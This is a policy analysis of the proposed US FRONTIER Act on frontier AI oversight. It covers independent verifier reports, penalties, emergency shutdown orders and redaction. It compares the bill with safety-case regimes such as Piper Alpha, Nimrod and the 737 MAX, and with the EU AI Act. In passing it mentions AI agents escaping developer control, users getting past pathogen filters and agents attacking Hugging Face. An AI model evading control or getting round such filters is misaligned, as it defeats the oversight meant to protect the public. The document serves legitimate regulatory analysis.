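OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. If an IVO had reported a deficiency in Astra's safeguards on 7 August, OpenAI could have waited until 6 September, three days after the release, to publish the report. The Under Secretary would have known before the release, but section 5 gives the Under Secretary no power to delay one. An IVO may report more often than every six months if the risks warrant it, and a good one would probably time its reports to planned releases.

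### Does the company have to fix the problem?

A company probably cannot be penalized for failing to reach the acceptable level of mitigation, because Section 5(p)(2) does not list that failure among the violations that can lead to a penalty.

| What the company does | Penalty under the July bill |
|---|---|
| Hires no IVO, refuses it access or misses a reporting deadline | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
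| Misstates or omits something material in its post-assessment report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Replies on time that it won't install the filter | None under section 5 |
| Breaks a promise in its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation per day, under section 4 |
| Defies an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for willful violations |

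A penalty of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year. That is about 22% of average annual revenue for a company whose total revenue over three years barely exceeds the bill's $5 billion threshold, but only 0.7% for a company earning $50 billion a year. A rich company could therefore afford to break the reporting rules, although a court could also order it to obey them.

Other parts of the bill also suggest that corrective action is voluntary. The IVO "recommends" it, and if a developer ignores its IVO's advice, the licensing rules address only whether the IVO keeps its license. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no duty to reach the acceptable level.

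The strongest evidence for a duty to make recommended fixes is in section 5(b), which extends "corrective action obligations under this section" to risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so the drafters evidently thought that section 5 contained such obligations. A violation of 5(b) can also lead to a penalty, so a government lawyer could argue that refusing a recommended fix is punishable. But 5(b) only extends obligations found elsewhere in section 5, and the only one that clearly applies to the developer is the duty to describe what it has done or intends to do. The developer must describe its steps "to implement the corrective actions", which suggests that it will take some, but I doubt that a court would impose a penalty of $1 million a day based on that wording.

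Regulations might create a clearer duty. Under section 3(c)(4), the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only an IVO has a license to lose, and the clause is part of a list about overseeing IVOs, so "corrective action" may mean that a careless IVO must correct its own methods. But everywhere else in the bill, the phrase means changes by the developer. If it means the same here, the Under Secretary could require the virus company to install its filter. The rule would still be hard to enforce, because section 5(p)(2) lists violations of parts of section 5, not of regulations under section 3.

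A company's own framework is a better route, because section 4(a) requires the company to comply with the framework it has published. If the virus company had promised in its framework to carry out its IVO's recommendations, refusing to install the filter would be a violation. Few companies would volunteer this promise. The Under Secretary could make it a minimum requirement for every framework, but only if courts let those requirements dictate what companies promise.

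ARI claims that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is usually true of the July bill, under which a very large developer must let an IVO judge its mitigations but doesn't have to pass. The claim is too strong if it includes general law, since a company that carelessly injures someone can already owe damages, though only after the harm. The claim also overlooks the emergency orders in section 8, which could force a company to add safeguards in the most dangerous cases.

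There are three reasons not to make an IVO's recommendations binding. IVOs are private bodies, and the Supreme Court has objected to private parties regulating others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), it struck down a law that let a group of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The acceptability test is so vague that two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, which makes it a poor basis for fines. If an adverse report could cost a company $1 million a day, the company would also have more reason to pressure or replace its IVO.

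Congress could answer the first objection and reduce the second by having the Under Secretary review each recommendation and decide whether to order it. The company could propose an alternative that worked equally well. In the virus example, the order would require the company to run the filter on the developers' interface by a certain date, so nobody would have to calculate total benefits and risks to check whether it had complied. The pressure on the IVO would remain, and reducing it would require better rules on who hires and dismisses IVOs.

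### How Commerce could stop a model

The July bill provides for a binding order if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that the developer's mitigation falls short in a way that poses such a risk. The Secretary could then stop the model directly. Under the June draft, the IVO had to refer such a risk to federal and state attorneys general instead, according to DLA Piper.

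The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order can be narrow. At the virus company, it could close the developers' interface until a filter was running and leave the chat app unaffected. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless its terms excluded them, so the company couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

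The process begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary may renew it if the facts at that time support a new finding.

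The timing could be tight for the government. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 April:

- By 11 April, the company may ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- If the company asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 11 May to rule.
- The provisional order expires on 16 May.

The Secretary must wait for the ruling before issuing a final order, and must issue it while the provisional order is still in force. That could leave five days to act. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the model could go back on sale, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts.

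The company's protections are also limited. Until a final order followed, a court could review a provisional order only on a constitutional claim. A company whose entire $50 billion in yearly revenue depended on the suspended model could lose about $6 billion in 45 days. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and would not make a new decision about whether the model was dangerous.

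A referral doesn't oblige the Secretary to act. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. A Secretary who opposed regulation could leave every referral unanswered. Congress would learn of any order within three days of its being issued.

Section 8 would also limit how the rest of the government can impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. ARI writes that in June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, creating a de facto licensing scheme. Under the bill, any such federal restriction, even one from the President, would have to go through the Secretary. It would need a stated basis and an expiry date, and the company could contest it.

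The FRONTIER Act could conflict with H.R. 9917, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after a reported incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act wouldn't recognize such a power based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the other law expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, a company could ask a court to decide which department had the authority to shut its model down, and the model might keep running in the meantime.

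### Deficient but not imminent

The number of deficient models the Secretary could stop depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Taken literally, this definition covers any model that poses a catastrophic risk today. The virus company's unfiltered interface would then qualify even if nobody had tried to misuse it.

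That reading is probably too broad. The 72-hour referral applies only when mitigation falls short "in a manner that poses" an imminent catastrophic risk, so the drafters must have expected that some inadequate mitigation would not pose one. The definition also doesn't mention benefits, so on the literal reading the Secretary could suspend a model whose benefits far outweighed its risks, even though its IVO had passed it. A court would more likely require signs that the disaster itself was close, such as a group using the model to grow a virus or an AI agent that had already escaped its developer's control.

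On this narrower reading, the Secretary cannot stop many deficient models. Suppose the IVO estimates that the virus company's model has a 1% chance over ten years of contributing to a million deaths. With benefits of $50 billion, the model clearly fails the acceptability test, but there is no evidence that anyone is preparing an attack. The company could receive four adverse reports in two years, answer each one on time, and never install the filter. Section 5 does not impose more severe consequences for repeated findings.

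The gap could also lead the IVO to misdescribe risks. Calling a risk imminent would require the IVO to refer its client for a possible shutdown, while calling it serious would lead only to more documents. An IVO that wanted to keep the client would therefore have a reason to prefer "serious", while one frustrated by two years of refusals might apply "imminent" too broadly to get the Secretary's attention. Either way, the Secretary would find it harder to tell how urgent a case was. If the Under Secretary could order a company to fix an ordinary deficiency, the IVO would have a third option and less reason to understate or exaggerate the risk.

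### Who would see the full report

The public would see only part of an IVO's report. A company may redact the report on much the same grounds as it may redact its framework, and the exception for risk-prevention mechanisms could cover most of what an IVO examines. However, redactions to the report must be reasonably necessary, a requirement that does not apply to redactions to the framework.

Some secrecy is sensible. If the virus company published the finding that its developers' interface had no filter, it would show would-be attackers which interface to use. But customers would learn almost nothing from a public version that mentioned only "a deficiency in one safeguard". The company could reveal how serious the deficiency was and whether it had been repaired, without saying where it was. The bill doesn't require even that, because neither the company's plan nor the IVO's opinion of it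 has to be published.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls private for a year, and publishes them if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. A similar rule for IVO reports would keep the details of a deficiency private while the company fixed it, and give the company a reason to finish the repair. The rule would need an exception for weaknesses that would still be dangerous to reveal after a year.

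The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports, may ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they think go too far. The review must take no more than 30 days. Journalists and researchers can't request one. The bill doesn't say what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction improper. But publishing an improperly redacted report would violate section 5(j), so the company could face penalties until it replaced the report.

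| Reader | Access to an IVO's regular report |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary | Full report from the start, and the supporting materials on request |
| US Attorney General | Redacted copy, with the full report and supporting materials on request |
| State attorneys general who sign up | Redacted copy, and possibly the full report |
| Public | Summary and redacted copy |

The bill is unclear about whether states would get unredacted reports. One clause gives them the redacted copy, but another lets them sign up for the reports that IVOs send to the Under Secretary, which are unredacted. The bill exempts the Under Secretary's copy from disclosure to the public under the Freedom of Information Act.

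The list of punishable violations may also contain an error. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and requires nothing of developers, but leaves out the duties to keep records for five years and to show officials the full report and supporting materials. If the virus company refused to hand over its filter tests, the Attorney General could seek a court order but apparently not a fine.

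The rules for the yearly compliance audit contradict each other more directly. Section 4(f) entitles the Under Secretary to the full text of anything a company publishes with redactions, but section 4(c) requires the company to send a redacted copy of the audit report and makes only a redacted version available on request. The better reading is that both duties apply, because sending the redacted copy doesn't prevent the company from sending the full one, though a company might argue that the specific rule for audits should prevail. Removing the words about redaction from section 4(c)(5) would settle the question and let the Attorney General see the full audit too.

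### Pressure without an order

Even if a company can legally ignore its IVO, pressure from customers might still lead it to fix a deficiency. A hospital or bank would have a good reason to avoid a supplier with an unrepaired deficiency, especially if its own insurer read the reports. This pressure would be strongest when the company's rivals had passed. If all five very large developers received adverse reports twice a year, customers would have no better supplier to switch to and might stop paying attention to the reports. Heavy redaction would also weaken the pressure, because buyers couldn't tell a minor weakness from a serious one.

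State attorneys general could sue over the same violations as the federal government, so they couldn't force a company to fix a deficiency under section 5 either. But they could enforce the reporting rules when a federal administration chose not to. In November, Democrats won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, which may make more states willing to challenge a Republican administration's inaction.

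If the federal government sued over the same violations as a state, the state's case would stop until the federal case ended. It would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution, so a lenient federal settlement might also end the state's case.

Section 9 preserves general state laws, which could be more useful than the bill's own penalties. If the virus company advertised that all its products block help with biological weapons after its IVO had reported otherwise, a state could sue it for deceiving customers. But the company could avoid that risk by removing the advertisement, without installing the filter.

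Under the floor preemption in Trahan's rewrite, a state might be able to require developers to carry out their IVOs' recommendations. The July text would probably block such a law because it would impose a new obligation concerning independent verification.

Lawsuits by victims could put the most money at stake. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the recommended filter cost $20 million and reduced the expected loss by $650 million, the virus company would have little defense for refusing it. The IVO's report would help prove that the company knew about the danger, and the company's written reply of 15 March would show what it decided. A jury might also award punitive damages if the company knowingly ignored a serious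 risk.

The risk of such a lawsuit would give the company's lawyers a strong reason to recommend the filter, though they might also advise the company to dispute the IVO's finding in writing. Victims would still have to prove that the model's help contributed to the attack, which could be very hard if the attackers had used several sources. The threat of damages would also stop growing once losses exceeded what the virus company could pay, as they would in a pandemic.

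## Industries where companies write their own safety plans

Meat plants, chemical factories and oil platforms already work under laws that resemble the FRONTIER Act. Each company must study its own dangers and write a plan for controlling them, but it chooses most of the measures itself. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach with two more familiar ones. Technology-based rules require particular equipment or methods, while performance-based rules require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it.

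Suppose an AI company's model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A technology-based rule might require a filter for pathogen-related content on every product. A performance-based rule might limit how often dangerous answers get through. A management-based rule would require the company to work out how people could misuse its model and write a plan to prevent it, and might also require the company to follow that plan.

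### When the approach should work

Performance-based rules work well if the government can measure results cheaply. Technology-based rules work well if companies operate similarly and their technology changes slowly, because one method then suits them all. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds and companies know much more than the government about their own risks.

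Food safety fits this description more closely than frontier AI does. Inspectors who relied on sight and smell couldn't detect bacteria, and laboratory results sometimes arrived after the meat had to ship. Plants also differed too much for a single required method to suit them all.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| The government can't easily measure the harm | Yes. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and tests of models are uncertain substitutes |
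| Companies or their technology vary widely | Partly. A few companies use similar methods, but the technology changes within months |
| Companies know more about their risks and controls | Partly. Staff know their models best but can't fully explain what the models do |
| The government can judge the plans and enforce them | Doubtful. The Under Secretary's office doesn't exist yet, and specialists are scarce |

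The second condition holds less strongly for some precautions than for others. Every large developer has to protect its model weights from theft, so detailed federal rules on computer security might suit them all. Tests for new capabilities change faster and are harder to prescribe. Coglianese and Lazer expect regulators to combine the approaches, and the FRONTIER Act could do the same if courts let the Under Secretary set substantive minimum requirements.

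There are only about five very large AI developers, so a government office could read and approve every framework before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require this. Federal rules on chemical accidents, by contrast, cover more than 15,000 sites under one program and more than 25,000 under another, far too many for officials to approve each plan first. Canada approves fish processors' plans before use, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has less money for the job, checks such plans afterward.

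### Paying for the plan and for the repair

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when a company will plan and act without being forced. Planning costs the company C. Carrying out the plan has a payoff, M, which can be negative and which the company learns only by planning. Without regulation, a company that cares only about money will plan if the expected payoff is greater than C, and will carry out the plan if M is positive.

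Some safety measures save companies money. A factory that uses less of a toxic chemical also buys less of it, so a law may only need to make the company look for savings. But if a pathogen filter costs the virus company $20 million and brings in no revenue, M is −$20 million, and the company will install it only if the expected penalty for leaving it out exceeds $20 million. With a total penalty of $100 million, the company would need to face more than a 20% chance of having to pay.

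Requiring companies to fix the hazards they find can discourage them from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so a study that costs less than that is worth doing. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard the regulator will make the company fix at a cost of $2 million, the expected payoff falls to −$100,000, and the company is better off not doing the study.

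A developer could make the same calculation about virology tests, since a dangerous result might force it to buy expensive safeguards. The law therefore has to require companies to look for dangers as well as fix them, but the FRONTIER Act would let each company decide how thoroughly to look.

### What researchers have measured

The best comparison comes from laws on toxic chemicals that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. These laws required manufacturing plants to review their production and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tracked just over 31,000 plants, some subject to such laws and others not. The plants subject to the laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than the others did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at the source, for example by changing a process so that it needed less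 of a chemical.

Comparing plants across states matters because pollution was also falling in states without these laws. Massachusetts credited its law with part of a 41% cut in the use of toxic chemicals and an 87% cut in emissions between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that several other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. The Massachusetts figures alone don't show how much of the reduction came from the law rather than from regional trends.

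The Massachusetts law required a state-authorized planner to certify each plan, but the company could keep the plan secret and didn't have to carry it out. Even so, about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This is encouraging for planning requirements, though probably much of the reason is that plants could save money by wasting fewer chemicals. Frontier developers, however, have fewer safeguards that pay for themselves.

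Bennear measured pollution using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own releases. Such reports need careful interpretation. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of program, closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the numbers. The false readings in Gujarat show how large the gap between reported and real pollution can get.

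Bennear had little earlier work to build on. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, found relatively few empirical studies of such programs and little effort to bring their results together.

Food safety can improve even when companies' safety plans are poor. In 1998 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors, starting with the largest plants, to identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and record whether they stayed within it. Salmonella in meat samples then fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses.

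One possible explanation is that the department also tested meat for bacteria against fixed limits, so a plant with good paperwork could still fail. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes, and I wouldn't credit the whole improvement to either the plans or the tests.

The department had inspectors in every meat plant, but many lacked the training to judge a plan. They could tell whether a plant followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures would control the bacteria. Officials in two large regional offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line the agency had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector just read the records. Three years into the program, most fish processors still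 had plans that broke the rules.

Chemical plants provide weaker evidence. The industry's damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the two federal planning rules date from 1992 and 1996, so part of the decline must have had other causes.

### Piper Alpha and the power to say no

Britain's offshore oil industry has a stricter version of the same approach, developed in response to a disaster. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an Occidental Petroleum platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked from the cover fitted in the valve's place and exploded. Two neighboring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, gas pipelines burst in the heat, and 167 people died.

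Workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform had to get a written permit before taking equipment apart, and the next shift was supposed to know which permits were open. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the platform's explosion, found that staff often departed from this procedure. A government inspector had visited only weeks before the explosion, but the visit was too superficial to reveal the problem. A compliance audit that checked only whether the procedure existed would have missed it too.

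The government accepted all 106 recommendations in Cullen's 1990 report. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations in 1992 required every operator to write a safety case for its installation.

The process has several steps:

1. The operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak or a collision with a ship.
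2. It shows how it controls them and why the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
3. It shows that its management system will keep those controls working, and that it has arrangements for auditing them.
4. The regulator's specialists examine the case and can ask for more evidence or changes.
5. The operator may run the platform only if the regulator accepts the case.

After its safety case is accepted, the operator must follow the arrangements it described, resubmit the case before making major changes, and, under the current rules, review it thoroughly at least every five years. Inspectors visit the platform to check whether it matches the document.

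The operator still chooses most of its own safeguards, as an AI developer would under the FRONTIER Act. But it has to persuade a skeptical outsider before it can earn any money, so a weak argument delays its revenue. An AI developer with a weak argument could keep selling its model while it exchanged documents with its IVO.

It is hard to tell whether the system has made platforms safer. Britain hasn't had another offshore disaster on that scale, and serious oil and gas leaks have become less common since the 1990s. But every operator came under the new system, so there is no comparable group without it. The government also made other changes at about the same time, including a technology-based rule requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which may explain some of the improvement.

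Luck alone could plausibly explain the absence of another disaster like Piper Alpha. Drilling in British waters began in 1964, so the industry had one disaster of this size in its first 24 years. If safety cases made no difference and the true rate stayed at one every 24 years, the chance of no such disaster in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be e^(−33/24), or about 25%. The decline in leaks is better evidence that safety cases work because leaks happen often enough to show a trend.

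### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

The British armed forces also adopted safety cases, under rules that took effect in September 2002. Four years later, a Royal Air Force patrol plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and touched a hot pipe in a bay that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod's safety case, completed in 2005, should have identified the danger.

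*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official investigation of the crash, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organizations had a chance to find the fault, and each failed in a different way.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane. At meetings in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately didn't disclose how much was unfinished.

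The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case. The team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and it later rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports, so its review gave no protection.

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods could have helped with the plane's safety case, but they took no part. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that most of them at the plane's home base didn't know the safety case existed.

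Haddon-Cave concludes that so many qualified people treated the job as a formality mainly because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Pressure to save money also contributed. The ministry was trying to cut the costs of its logistics organization by 20% in five years, and officers learned that staying within budget helped their careers more than airworthiness did. They had warnings from fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, and from a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

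Thirty years without a disaster was much weaker evidence that the Nimrods were safe than their assessors assumed. By the rule of three, that record rules out only a yearly chance of disaster above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Even that assumes the risk stayed the same, but the Nimrods had grown older, gained new refueling equipment and begun flying more.

An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. If three years pass without a catastrophe, the same calculation rules out only a yearly chance of catastrophe above about 63%. And a company replaces its models far more often than the air force replaced its planes, so a good record with one model may be weak evidence that the next is safe.

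Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents in back offices, sometimes for equipment they had never examined. They gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones, and they set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it could fail. Auditors mostly checked the process. In his 2017 speech, he quoted a former railway inspector, who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that the question of whether a safety case is adequate "is seldom asked". The FRONTIER Act requires someone to ask that question, at least for the largest developers.

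Food regulation has had the same problem on a smaller scale. The London Review of Books compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose food-safety plan contained false claims that inspectors missed.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly, but he proposed making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases", and having front-line staff help write and update them. His advice applies fairly directly to AI. The engineers who run the virus company's filter should help write the framework, and the company's IVO should ask them where the filter fails. The Under Secretary could also require each IVO report to list the open hazards and the documents the lead assessor read, a requirement that would have made signing much harder for QinetiQ.

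### What Boeing's regulator didn't know

The Boeing 737 MAX faced a much tougher process than the Nimrod's safety case did, because no airline could fly it until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the design. Two of the planes still crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. It designed MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading and left the software out of the pilots' manual.

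The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. US law has long allowed this, because the agency can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Selected Boeing employees approved designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. A much smaller FAA office supervised them. As the project went on, the FAA handed over more of the work, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

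The agency missed several important facts:

- **The software became more powerful.** Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change.
- **A pilot had reacted too slowly.** In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Investigators for a House committee found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about the test.
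- **Staff misled the officials who set training.** Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed.

A company can likewise learn that its assessor's information is out of date. Suppose an IVO passes a model that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer lets the model run laboratory equipment. The IVO's seven-day deadline for correcting its finding would start only when the IVO learned of the change. Requiring companies to announce such changes in advance would have helped the FAA and would help an IVO.

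The FAA also let the MAX keep flying despite a known risk of more crashes. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots while Boeing worked on the software, but it grounded the planes only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but tightened control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and assign its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose important information about new safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical work. The act also forbids managers from interfering with employees doing the FAA's work and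 strengthens protection for whistleblowers.

These changes dealt with design approval and couldn't prevent every failure in the factory. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. In response, the FAA refused to let Boeing increase production until its quality controls improved.

The bill's auditors and IVOs would come from outside the company, which is an advantage over aviation, where the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA remained Boeing employees. But outside auditors and IVOs may still feel some of the same pressure if the company can replace them.

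### What separates the successes from the failures

Four things seem to matter most when a company writes its own safety plan: whether outside reviewers can reject it, whether there is accident data to learn from, whether the reviewers know as much as the company's engineers, and whether they keep checking after the first review.

| Case | Who could refuse | Data on past failures | Outsiders' expertise | Repeated checks |
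|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore platforms after 1992 | The regulator, before operation | Frequent leaks and past accidents | Specialist inspectors | Inspections and regular reviews |
| Nimrod | The ministry's project team | Leaks and a burst duct, which few people heeded | A qualified adviser who didn't read the reports | Little use of the safety case after sign-off |
| 737 MAX | The FAA, before sale | Decades of flight records, then a crash | Skilled staff without key facts | Continued oversight, but late action |
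| Frontier AI under the bill | Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Few incidents and no known catastrophe | IVOs that don't exist yet | IVO reports at least every six months |

The power to refuse isn't enough. The ministry and the FAA both had it, but the ministry's team didn't read what it approved, and the FAA didn't know what Boeing's tests had found. Frequent visits aren't enough either, because the meat inspectors were in the plants every day and couldn't judge the plans. The offshore system has all four features, which may be why it has held up better. Still, these are a few well-known examples, and inquiries examine safety cases that fail, so the ones that work are less well documented.

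The FRONTIER Act is strongest on repeated checks. Its reports, due every six months, would be more frequent than the offshore reviews, though AI systems also change much faster than platforms do. The Act relies on a market for expertise that has not yet formed. Its clearest weakness is that nobody could stop a deficient model unless the risk was imminent.

Accident data is the hardest of the four for Congress to supply. Offshore regulators can learn from small leaks because engineers understand how a leak becomes an explosion, including how fast gas spreads, what ignites it and how strong a blast wall has to be. The bill's 72-hour incident reports could become a similar record for AI, covering serious failures such as stolen weights and escaped agents. The record would be more useful if it also included smaller failures, such as users getting past a filter.

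Nobody knows how often a small AI failure leads to a large one. Suppose companies report 200 cases in a year in which someone got past a pathogen filter, and none leads to an outbreak. If the cases are independent, the rule of three puts the chance of an outbreak below 1.5% per case. That hardly constrains the risk, because at 1.5%, another 200 cases would cause an average of three outbreaks.

The record would also go out of date quickly. An oil platform can run for decades with much the same equipment, while a developer may replace its best model several times in a year. Gas leaks also don't adapt to precautions, but people who want to misuse a model look for its weakest safeguard, and a method that failed 200 times may succeed once someone improves it.

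Companies in the older industries also had more to lose from their own accidents. Occidental lost its platform, and Boeing lost billions of dollars while its planes were grounded. The developer of a model that helped someone start a pandemic might keep its offices, computers and much of its business if investigators couldn't prove the model's role.

Offshore safety and aircraft certification improved largely because governments investigated disasters and changed the rules. Learning this way is tolerable only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from. A regulator of frontier AI would have to act on near misses and test results, as the FAA could have done when its analysts predicted 15 more crashes.

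## Laws and proposals that let someone else set the standard

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose its own risk thresholds and hire the IVO that judges its safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. A European law already gives at least one of these jobs to someone else, and American proposals would do the same.

### Europe's right to object

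The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models individually. CSIS found that, compared with any US state law, the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

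Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act gives little detail on how, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission that it complies with the act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

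The safety chapter leaves developers much of the choice they would have under the FRONTIER Act. Each signatory writes a framework, defines levels of risk and decides which levels it will accept. It must justify its criteria, allow a margin of safety, and not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The virus company could still propose a threshold of 95% on its virology test. But it would have to send its full reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the AI Office could find the reasoning inadequate.

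The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the company to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

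The Commission can act before a danger is imminent, which is the biggest difference from the FRONTIER Act. After testing the virus company's unfiltered interface for software developers, it could require the company to add a filter. If the company had $50 billion in revenue, refusing could cost it $1.5 billion, whereas refusing an IVO's recommendation to add the same filter under the July bill would probably cost it nothing. The Commission can also make a company's promise binding, so a company that offered to install the filter in June couldn't quietly drop the plan.

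By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that contested cases could be slow. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. An AI company might replace the model in question several times in that time.

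The AI Act also applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Code asks signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, but CSIS notes that the act itself doesn't require this.

### Government testing before release

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the government to test the most powerful models itself. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and has long experience with nuclear weapons. The program would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

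Under the bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would try to break the models' safeguards with methods at least as strong as those it expected real attackers to use. A developer that didn't take part could not release its model, even as a free download, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas $1 million a day is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

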